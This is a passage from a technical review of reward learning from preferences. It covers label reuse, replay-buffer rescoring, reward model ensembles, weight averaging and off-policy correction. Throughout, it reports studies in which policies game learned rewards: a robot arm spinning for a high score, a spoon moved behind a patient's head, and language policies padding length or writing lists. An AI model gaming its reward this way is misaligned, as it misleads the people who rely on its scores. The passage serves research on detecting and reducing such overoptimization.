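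Plasticity loss is unlikely to matter much when a team fits a reward model once to a shuffled set of labels, because neither the data nor the targets change. It could matter if the team keeps training the same model as new labels arrive. Klein and colleagues describe supervised learning experiments, with no self-generated targets, in which networks trained first on a small part of the data generalized worse, even after later training on all of it. However, reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so they may respond differently from networks that start with random weights.

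Resets lose most of their purpose when the labels are fixed. In deep reinforcement learning, a reset network starts again with much more experience than its predecessor had at the beginning. If a team trains a reward model for two passes, restores its original weights and trains it for two more passes on the same labels, it will end up with roughly the same model as after the first two, using twice the computation. Resetting only some layers might still act as regularization, since Nikishin and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which this improved performance, but that benefit would not come from escaping bad early data.

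World models resemble reward models more closely than value networks do. World models and reward models both learn from targets that their own predictions don't affect, and a policy can exploit the errors of either. The most relevant result here is therefore Dorka and colleagues' finding that a moderate amount of reuse works best and that held-out error can help find that amount. However, a world model keeps receiving data on what happened when the policy acted on its predictions, while a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels does not.

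## Learning rewards from preferences in control tasks

Most experiments on heavy replay use an exact reward from the simulator. In preference-based control, a reward model trains many times on a small set of labels, and the agent trains many times on stored steps whose rewards come from that model. Researchers can hide the simulator's true reward during training and use it afterwards to check what the agent learned.

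### A few hundred labels for millions of steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari agents on rewards learned from human comparisons. While the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and the reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

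The robot tasks used 700 human labels each, and the Atari games used 5,500 each. Each label took three to five seconds, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. In all eight robot tasks, agents trained on human labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although each result with human labels came from a single run. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level.

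The Atari reward models trained on about one label for every 10 steps the agent took, and a run lasted 50 million steps. That makes about 5 million uses of 5,500 labels, or roughly 900 per label, whereas most language reward models make one to three passes over their data. Christiano and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reuse, so their results show only that such heavy reuse can work alongside strong controls on overfitting.

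One control was to train several reward models, usually three, and average their normalized scores. Each model trained on a bootstrap sample, which draws as many labels as the dataset contains, with replacement. The chance that a given label is never drawn from a dataset of n labels is

(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

The team held out the same share, 1/e, to validate each model. If these were the labels the draw missed, each model in a 700-label task would train on about 442 different labels and test on the other 258. Only about 5% of labels would be missing from all three training sets, so validation would waste very little of the human effort.

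The held-out labels also set the strength of a penalty on large weights. The team adjusted the penalty to keep

1.1 ≤ validation loss / training loss ≤ 1.5

If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher validation loss is a sign of memorization and calls for a stronger penalty, while a lower one leaves room for a closer fit. Unlike a fixed number of passes, this rule adapts as labels arrive.

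The reward model also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

The loss on a mistaken label then never exceeds 3.0. If other labels support a gap of five points between two clips, one contrary label pulls against that gap about a ninth as strongly as it would under the ordinary formula.

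These controls can't compensate for labels that don't cover the policy's later behavior. When the team collected all the labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

### Rescoring the replay buffer

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which learn from recent experience, because the predicted reward kept changing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used SAC, which learns from a replay buffer. The agent first explored for 10,000 steps without labels, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Then, on the walking and running tasks, a teacher labeled a new batch of clip pairs every 20,000 steps. After each batch, the algorithm trained the reward model on the labels collected so far and used it to recalculate the reward of every step in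 the replay buffer.

Without this rescoring, each record would keep the score it received when the agent stored it. On a four-legged walking task, 1,400 labels arrived in 20 batches of 70, so the buffer would mix scores from 20 versions of the reward model, the earliest fitted to only 70 labels. Records from the exploration period would also keep their novelty bonus. Suppose an early version scored a stumble at 0.5 and a later one scored it at −0.5. If the buffer held equal numbers of old and new stumbles, the value network would learn an average reward of 0, which neither version predicts.

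Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that training on such outdated rewards could be unstable, and that rescoring significantly improved performance on this task over ten runs. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A script produced these labels from the true reward, so they contained no human mistakes. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, also rescored all stored steps after each reward update when they trained a traffic-light controller on labels from a language model.

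A learned reward can also be safer than a handwritten one. An agent trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward for walking earned the maximum score while using only one leg. PEBBLE used 200 human labels to train the agent to walk on both legs.

### One error in every matching record

Rescoring keeps the buffer consistent, but it also copies the current reward model's mistakes into old experience. Suppose the model overrates a crouching posture by 0.2, and the agent crouches in 5% of 200,000 stored steps. Rescoring would write the error into 10,000 records. PEBBLE used batches of 1,024 on these tasks, so about 51 records in each batch would contain it. In the 20,000 steps before the next labels arrived, the value network would train on the error about a million times at a replay ratio of 1 and about 33 million times at a ratio of 32.

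These counts exaggerate the difference, because repeating an error doesn't make it larger. If the agent could hold the crouch forever and γ were 0.99, the value network would overestimate the total reward by at most

0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

In a stable network, more replay would move the estimate toward this limit faster, but not past it. The main danger of a high replay ratio is that the policy gets more updates in which to exploit the error before a person sees the result. PEBBLE's reward models also had outputs bounded between −1 and 1, which limited how wrong any single score could be.

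The corresponding advantage of rescoring is that a label that corrects the reward model also corrects all 10,000 records at the next update. The value network and the policy still need further training to undo the effects of the old scores. *RIME* (2024), which studies noisy preferences, describes how a biased reward model distorts the value network, which then gives the policy a poor learning signal and erases what the policy gained during exploration.

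Some agents learn only from a fixed set of recordings. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) names overoptimization of the learned reward as one of two main reasons these agents need so many labels. Its method lowers the discount factor γ where several value estimates disagree most. In the crouching example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 would cut the largest overestimate from 20 to 2, but the agent would also give less weight to real long-term rewards.

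Some methods also reuse the labels by having the reward model label new data for its own training. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) generated new clips with a learned simulator and used the reward model to choose the winner of each pair. Wrong choices can make the next version of the reward model worse, so they kept only pairs on which the model was confident and its predictions varied little. This filter can't catch errors that the model makes confidently and consistently.

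### A reward that trained only one policy

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether that reward could also train a new policy. They froze the finished reward model, trained a randomly initialized policy on it with the same algorithm, and measured both policies by the true reward.

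The main experiment used HalfCheetah, the two-legged running task, and 2,000 simulated labels with realistic noise. The original policy trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the labels arrived in 50 rounds. For each training length, the researchers trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

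Extra passes over the labels can't explain this. Every reward model trained for five passes per round, regardless of run length. If those passes covered all the labels collected so far, first-round labels received 250 passes in both short and long runs. The number of policy steps per label did change, rising from 500 to 4,000.

McKinney and colleagues suspect the content of the labels was responsible. In an 8-million-step run, the policy trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, so it soon ran well and most clips showed good running. The reward model had few examples of the transition from bad running to good. The original policy had already made that transition, but a new one starts with random movements and needs a reward that guides it through. Held-out labels from the same run would also include few examples of the transition.

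The mechanism was visible in a simpler task, where an agent earned its reward by staying in one of two rooms. It therefore rarely visited the other room, and the reward model sometimes gave that room very high scores. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

The evidence that longer training hurts new policies comes from only one running task with a simple true reward, and the effect was not noticeable in a small grid world. The problem matters when a team wants to reuse the reward model with a larger network or a better algorithm. A team that needs only the original policy can discard the reward model.

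*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from using feedback to correct an existing reward formula. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance declined when the new policy trained for far more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for both.

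### High test accuracy and a useless policy

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found failures even with accurate reward models and many noise-free labels. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and stopped when validation loss had not improved for 10 passes through the data. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. The table shows averages over three runs.

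| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so weak policy training did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failing policy folded the arm up and spun it, earning a predicted reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target. Speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, and the failing policy moved the arm far faster than anything in that data.

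In the feeding task, nearly all recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient. Most test movements also came from the front, where the mistaken rule gives the right answer.

The number of comparisons makes the dataset look larger than it was. The team paired each of the 324 recorded runs with every other, so each run appeared in 323 comparisons. Because the labels contained no noise, the 323 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determined the other 52,003. The test set came from 60 separate runs, which rules out simple memorization of the training runs, but those 60 came from the same kind of policy as the training runs.

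Training on more preference comparisons didn't reliably produce better policies. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in the feeding task from 6% to 60%. In the reaching task, the same increase raised the reward model's test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. With noisy labels, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

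A comparison of two network sizes shows why accuracy can mislead. Tien and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward with EPIC, a metric that is zero for equivalent rewards. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the kind of data used for training (0.21, compared with 0.23 for the smaller network), but further from it in the situations its policy reached (0.71, compared with 0.60).

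The team tried penalizing the policy for leaving the region that the labels covered, using a separate network to estimate how far outside it the policy was. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network too. Changing the reward model's inputs worked better. In the scratching task, adding an explicit signal for a successful scratch greatly improved the policy, although success could already be computed from the measurements in the reward model's input.

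Collecting labels repeatedly didn't solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues recorded 10 runs of the latest policy, labeled every pairing of those runs with each other and with the original runs, and continued training the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but true reward and success remained poor. This seems to conflict with the Pong result, where labels from later behavior were essential. One possible reason is that the reward model had already learned the wrong rule before the additional training, but they described the experiment as preliminary and didn't test this explanation. New labels may therefore be necessary in many tasks but not sufficient.

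### Replay ratios and resets

No published control study appears to have varied the replay ratio or reset the agent's networks while learning the reward from preferences. Nikishin and colleagues tested resets with the benchmarks' own rewards, and PEBBLE kept SAC's standard settings. The closest experiment involves language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a summarization baseline that resets the value network but leaves the reward function unchanged.

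*Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) studies the primacy bias at high replay ratios in control agents that learn a world model. The paper's definition of primacy bias excludes overfitting to a fixed dataset, so the term could apply to a reward model only if that model trains on successive batches of labels.

Resets might help a preference-trained agent by discarding value estimates learned from outdated scores, since the new network would train only on a freshly rescored buffer. They could also expose the weakness that McKinney and colleagues found, because a reset policy, like their new policies, has to learn again from a reward model that may score bad behavior inaccurately. The reset policy would still have the old experience to learn from, but the same reward model would score it.

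Resetting the reward model raises different problems. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, in small grid worlds, agents did much better when the reward model's random starting values happened to favor the goal, so a reset could help or hurt by chance. But keeping the old weights can stall learning. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a reward network trained first on demonstrations almost stopped changing when training switched to preferences, because its gradients fell to nearly zero.

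Running PEBBLE at replay ratios of 1, 8 and 32, with and without resets, and training the same agents on the true reward for comparison would fill much of this gap. If both groups collapsed at a ratio of 32, the value network would be the likely cause. If only the preference-trained agents collapsed, errors in their learned reward would be the better explanation.

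## Ensembles of reward models

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, or a reward model is used to pick the highest-scoring answer, the winning estimate is often too high. This is called the winner's curse. If two actions are each worth 10 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 10.56. An ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task, can reduce this excess because its members make partly different mistakes. Control researchers have used ensembles to reuse experience more heavily, and RLHF researchers have used them to make rewards harder to exploit.

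### Ten value networks at a replay ratio of 20

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduced REDQ, which extends SAC from two value networks to ten. After each action, the algorithm repeats four steps 20 times, for a replay ratio of 20:

1. Draw a random batch of records from the replay buffer.
2. Pick two of the ten networks at random.
3. Build each record's target from its observed reward and the lower of the two networks' estimates for the next situation.
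4. Move all ten networks toward that target.

It then updates the policy once, toward actions with a high average estimate across all ten networks. If i and j are the two networks picked, the target is

target = r + γ · min(Q_i(s′, a′), Q_j(s′, a′))

plus SAC's usual bonus for varied actions.

The number of networks in the minimum controls how optimistic the target is. Suppose again that two actions are equally good, and that each network's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. We score each action by the lowest of M estimates and choose the action with the higher score.

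| Estimates in the minimum (M) | Average error of the chosen action's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.56 |
| 2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −1.21 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the average error falls as M grows and doesn't depend on the total number of networks. Adding networks therefore makes their average steadier without making the targets more pessimistic. The proof assumes that the networks' errors are independent, which is doubtful when all ten learn from the same records and targets.

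On four simulated walking and hopping tasks, REDQ learned much faster than SAC did at its usual ratio of 1. It also did slightly better than MBPO, which trains partly on experience generated by a learned world model and takes about 75% longer to run. Raising SAC's ratio to 20 worked badly on the two hardest tasks, where its value estimates were too high in some situations and too low in others. A version that averaged all the networks without taking a minimum did better than SAC at a ratio of 20, but still learned much more slowly than REDQ.

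REDQ's estimates were slightly too low, but by nearly the same amount everywhere, which does little harm to the ranking of actions. Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble made learning unstable with more than three networks, because the estimates became so low that the error built up from one target to the next. Picking the pair at random mattered less, since five fixed pairs worked about as well.

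Ten networks take a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with two networks that use dropout and layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside each layer. Dropout's randomness makes each network's estimates vary slightly each time, much as estimates vary across a larger ensemble. Returns were similar to REDQ's overall, slightly lower on the humanoid task and higher on the hopping task. One environment step with its 20 updates took about 0.95 seconds, compared with 2.3 to 2.4 for REDQ. Normalization was important to the design, so the result doesn't show that dropout alone can replace an ensemble. In the resets experiments, dropout without normalization had made SAC much worse.

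### Three ways to combine reward scores

The simplest ensemble reward is the mean of the members' scores. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score instead. Variance-penalized scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

An invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5 shows what each rule can catch.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
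|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Odd | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Padded | 0 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

One of the five models scores the odd answer far too high, which lifts that answer's mean score above the good answer's. Both cautious rules correct this. But all five models score the padded answer too high, so every rule ranks it first.

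The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. The logistic loss ignores constant offsets, so one model might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others. That model would then set the minimum every time, and the other four would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centered near zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because a constant offset cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

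### Five reward models trained on the same labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules against a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained for five passes on the same labels and differing only in their random seeds, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The team ran the experiments once with noise-free labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

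In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with noise-free labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either cautious rule. Despite the 75% gain, the ensembles' answers to individual prompts beat a single model's only about 58% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from avoiding a minority of very bad answers.

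The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often each ensemble's policy beat those of single reward models when the labels were noisy.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | RL, mean | RL, variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 58% | 61% | 51% | 59% |
| 1.3 billion | 72% | 74% | 56% | 63% |

The reinforcement learning figures vary by three or four points depending on which single model is the opponent, but the gap between the rules appears at both sizes. The gap may arise partly because a policy in training can keep moving toward answers that a single member overrates. With noisy labels, disagreement between members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

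Neither cautious rule eliminated overoptimization in reinforcement learning by itself. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the gold reward. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

These results are encouraging for heavy reuse, since five passes over labels that are 25% wrong would be expected to make a reward model memorize mistakes. But the study didn't vary the number of passes, so it can't show whether ensembles make extra passes safer. It also flipped labels at random, which doesn't reproduce the preferences that real labelers share for things like length.

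### Members that differ before fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly equal accuracy on held-out labels, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

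The team compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds and ensembles of five that shared a pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged the best-of-n results against ordinary outputs from the starting policy. With the largest proxy models, the win rates were 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 90% for the pretraining-seed ensemble.

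The ranking was the same in reinforcement learning. The larger model's score often fell late in optimization with single reward models, and in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it fell only for the smallest models. The larger model was trained on the same labels as the proxies, so its scores could have failed to reflect errors they shared. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those labels showed more exploitation.

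Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. In the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

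This evidence also bears on Anthropic's split-half test, which used two reward models trained on separate halves of the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap between their scores may understate the amount of exploitation.

Using existing models from different developers would avoid repeated pretraining, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different families on solutions to math problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but with longer training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

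### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the weights of several reward models to make a single model, as a substitute for an ensemble. They fine-tuned the reward models from the same pretrained language model, with different learning rates, dropout rates, data orders and starting checkpoints. Training takes as much compute as for an ordinary ensemble, but scoring an answer takes no more than with a single model.

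Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. It works here because fine-tuning from the same pretrained model leaves the weights close enough that points between them also perform well. Models with different pretraining seeds therefore can't usefully be averaged, even though they make the best ensembles.

Weight averaging may also reduce memorization. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many models' scores makes the feature's effect proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A feature that only 20% of runs learn, such as a quirk that happens to fit some mislabeled pairs, keeps 20% of its effect when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps 90% and 81%. A preference for length that every run learns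 would keep its full effect under both methods.

When the team flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fitted fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged one and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. In reinforcement learning with clean labels, a policy trained with WARM beat a policy trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The gold-style score still fell eventually, and averaging ten models delayed the fall but gave no higher peak than averaging six.

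A language model both labeled the training data and judged the final summaries, so the experiments provide little evidence about biases that human labelers share. To save computation, the team tested score averaging with only two reward models. Weight averaging did better when both methods used two models, but the team did not compare its results for six and ten models with score-averaged ensembles of the same size.

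### Why five models can be worth fewer than two

Let each of J reward models have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors. The variance of the mean score's error contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by J²:

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ², so the standard deviation falls only to 0.77 of a single model's. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce it below √0.5, or about 0.71, of a single model's.

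| Correlation between errors | Error with 5 models | Limit with many models | Independent models that 5 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.3 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used this formula to study best-of-n. If every model's scores are correctly centered and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v bounds the variance of the mean's error. At a correlation of 0.5, five models choosing among 1,000 answers have the same limit as one model choosing among 1,000^0.6, or about 63. With unlimited models, the limit would be the same as for one model choosing among about 32.

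They also proved that no calculation based on the scores alone can reveal an error that every member shares. If all five models score an answer at 3, its true quality might be 3, or it might be 0 with every model three points too high. The scores and the disagreement between them are identical in both cases, so a team needs outside evidence, such as new human judgments, to tell the cases apart.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a similar result for policies. As more reward models from independent training runs are averaged, the ideal policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy had trained on the average reward over all possible runs. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, but any bias in that average reward remains. The theorem is a poor guide to how many models are enough, because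 its worst-case constant is nearly five billion when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the KL coefficient is 0.1.

Reward models trained on the same labels share any errors in those labels. In the earlier example of a single comparison, prolonged training widened the gap between two scores to 4.57, in the wrong direction if the label was wrong. Five models trained on that label for the same length of time would each reach a gap of 4.57, and so would their mean. Using different random seeds helps only with errors that come from the seeds, such as how each network scores answers unlike any in its training data. An ensemble is therefore unlikely to fix the problems caused by too many passes over a fixed set of labels.

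The errors of reward models in an ensemble can be highly correlated. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. They measured errors against the scores of another learned model, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by all four, so the true correlation may be lower.

### Separate labels for each member

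Training each ensemble member on different labels would make the members' errors less correlated. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, ensemble members usually differ in random seed and sometimes in bootstrapped data. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their reward models on a bootstrap sample, which leaves out about 37% of the labels.

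Lower correlation doesn't automatically make the ensemble more accurate, because each member also learns from less data. The tradeoff is easy to calculate for a simple estimate such as an average. Let v be the variance that label noise causes in a model trained on all the labels.

| Training data for each of 5 members | Variance of one member | Correlation | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
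| All the labels | v | 1 | v |
| A bootstrap sample | 2v | 0.5 | 1.2v |
| A separate fifth | 5v | 0 | v |

Training each of five reward models on a separate fifth of the feedback removes the correlation between their errors, but their mean is no more accurate than one model trained on all of it. Training the models on bootstrap samples gives slightly worse results than either. Random seeds add further variance, which averaging reduces whether the models are trained on separate fifths, bootstrap samples or all the feedback.

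With few labels, splitting is likely to be worse than this calculation suggests. Splitting 5,000 labels among five reward models would give each 1,000, about half of what Gao and colleagues' models needed to do noticeably better than chance. Averaging the five models wouldn't recover what one model could have learned from all 5,000. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* similarly justifies training every ensemble member on all the data on the grounds that less data leads to higher validation loss and poorer performance.

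Splitting the comparisons among the models could still help against memorization. If only one of five models sees the lone comparison, and the other four score its two outputs equally, the mean gap after prolonged training is 4.57/5, or 0.91, instead of 4.57. Worst-case scoring would go further and ignore a chance win that only one member had seen. It would also ignore a correct label on a rare pair that only one member had seen, so the team would lose some good information.

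Disagreement also becomes more informative when members are trained on separate labels, because they will often differ on a mislabeled pair that members trained on the same labels can all be confident about. But the variance between members is then the variance of models trained on only a fifth of the data each. In the simple case it is about five times the variance of their mean, so a penalty based on it needs a smaller λ.

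The studies of language model ensembles above trained every member on the full training set, so the case for splitting the data between members remains theoretical. An experiment could test it by training five-member ensembles on 10,000 noisy gold labels for one, two and five passes, giving each member either all the labels, a bootstrap sample or a separate fifth. Comparing the gold reward at equal KL divergence would show whether splitting protects against repeated passes and whether that protection outweighs the lost accuracy.

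### Cost, caution and confident agreement

Five reward models take about five times the computation of one to train and run, but they need no extra labels, so an ensemble can be worthwhile where expert comparisons cost several dollars each. Some designs reduce the computation by sharing most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that put several final layers on one shared network, and others that give each member its own low-rank adapter. It cites a comparison in which the adapters protected better against exploitation. This fits the theory, since members that differ only in their final layer have little room to make different mistakes.

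A second objection is that cautious scoring gives low scores to good answers that are unusual. With five independent errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, and the shortfall is larger where the models are less certain. A policy might therefore avoid an excellent answer because the training data contained nothing like it. This is less dangerous for reward models than for value networks, because the underestimates can't compound through later training targets, so the harm is limited to missed improvements.

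Teams can also adjust the amount of caution. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes objectives based on a lower confidence bound, which typically subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes deriving the penalty from a single principle, using a reward model that outputs a probability distribution instead of one score. One version imagines an adversary who can shift that distribution but pays for the KL divergence. For a normal distribution, if τ is the price per nat, the adversary's best choice leaves a reward of

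mean − variance / (2τ)

This is variance-penalized scoring with λ = 1/(2τ). The derivation explains the form of the penalty, but a team still has to choose τ.

The benefit of cautious scoring rules over the plain mean varies. It was clear in reinforcement learning with noisy labels, when measured against a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. Afrin and Shihab compared six scoring rules on 120 school mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and both worst-case and variance-penalized scoring did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The model writing the answers was weak, and only about 3% of them were correct, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

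Confident agreement among ensemble members far from the training data is the hardest problem to fix. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too little for answers unlike their training data. If every member has learned that slightly longer summaries are better, they can all extend that trend to summaries of any length. The variance penalty is then close to zero for unfamiliar answers, where it is most needed.

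One response is to penalize an answer directly for its distance from the policy's earlier answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's internal features for an answer with those for answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. It penalizes differences most in directions where the earlier answers hardly varied, so the penalty can apply even when every reward model would give the answer a high score. The penalty works only if the features reflect what has changed, and it can also discourage real improvements. In the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, the policy seemed to exploit a separate network that estimated distance from the labeled data. A penalty calculated from feature statistics doesn't need such a network, but the policy might still find bad answers whose features look ordinary.

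## Old labels, new labels and restarts over several rounds of feedback

When every reward model in an ensemble misjudges unfamiliar answers, developers can correct the errors by collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. They usually repeat this in rounds, and in each round they have to decide how much to keep of the earlier labels, reward model and partly trained policy.

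### Why labels lose relevance

An old label stays as accurate as when it was collected, but it becomes less useful when the policy stops producing outputs like the two the label compares. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why more labels of the same kind may not help. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training makes it most accurate on the outputs in its data. Even with unlimited labels on the reference policy's outputs, training would produce the best approximation for those outputs, and different reward model weights would fit the policy's later outputs better.

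The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, but to weight each one by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair:

weight = (π(chosen) · π(rejected)) / (π_ref(chosen) · π_ref(rejected))

If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the label comparing them counts six times as much. Weighting labels this way produced significantly better policies than standard RLHF or DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks, without any new labels.

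Reweighting works only while the policy stays fairly close to its starting point, because a few labels soon carry nearly all the weight. Suppose the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio is normally distributed, and the policy has moved K nats from the reference policy. Then N weighted labels are worth only about

N · e^(−4K)

equally weighted ones. With 20,000 labels, that leaves about 2,700 at half a nat, 370 at one nat and 7 at two nats. Policies in RLHF often move much further than this. Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 keeps more labels in use, but it corrects only part of the mismatch.

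Artificial labels are another way to avoid asking people. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a reward model, then updated the reward model on pairs of answers, labelling the new policy's answer as better than the old policy's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO without these updates.

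But the new answers are better only if the policy training worked. If the policy has started to exploit the reward model, these updates train the reward model to prefer the exploits to the old answers. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the old reward model strongly prefers the old answer, but a successful exploit scores well, so it passes this filter.

New human labels don't have this circularity, though their value depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that collecting labels throughout policy training was important for summarization but not for simpler tasks involving writing style.

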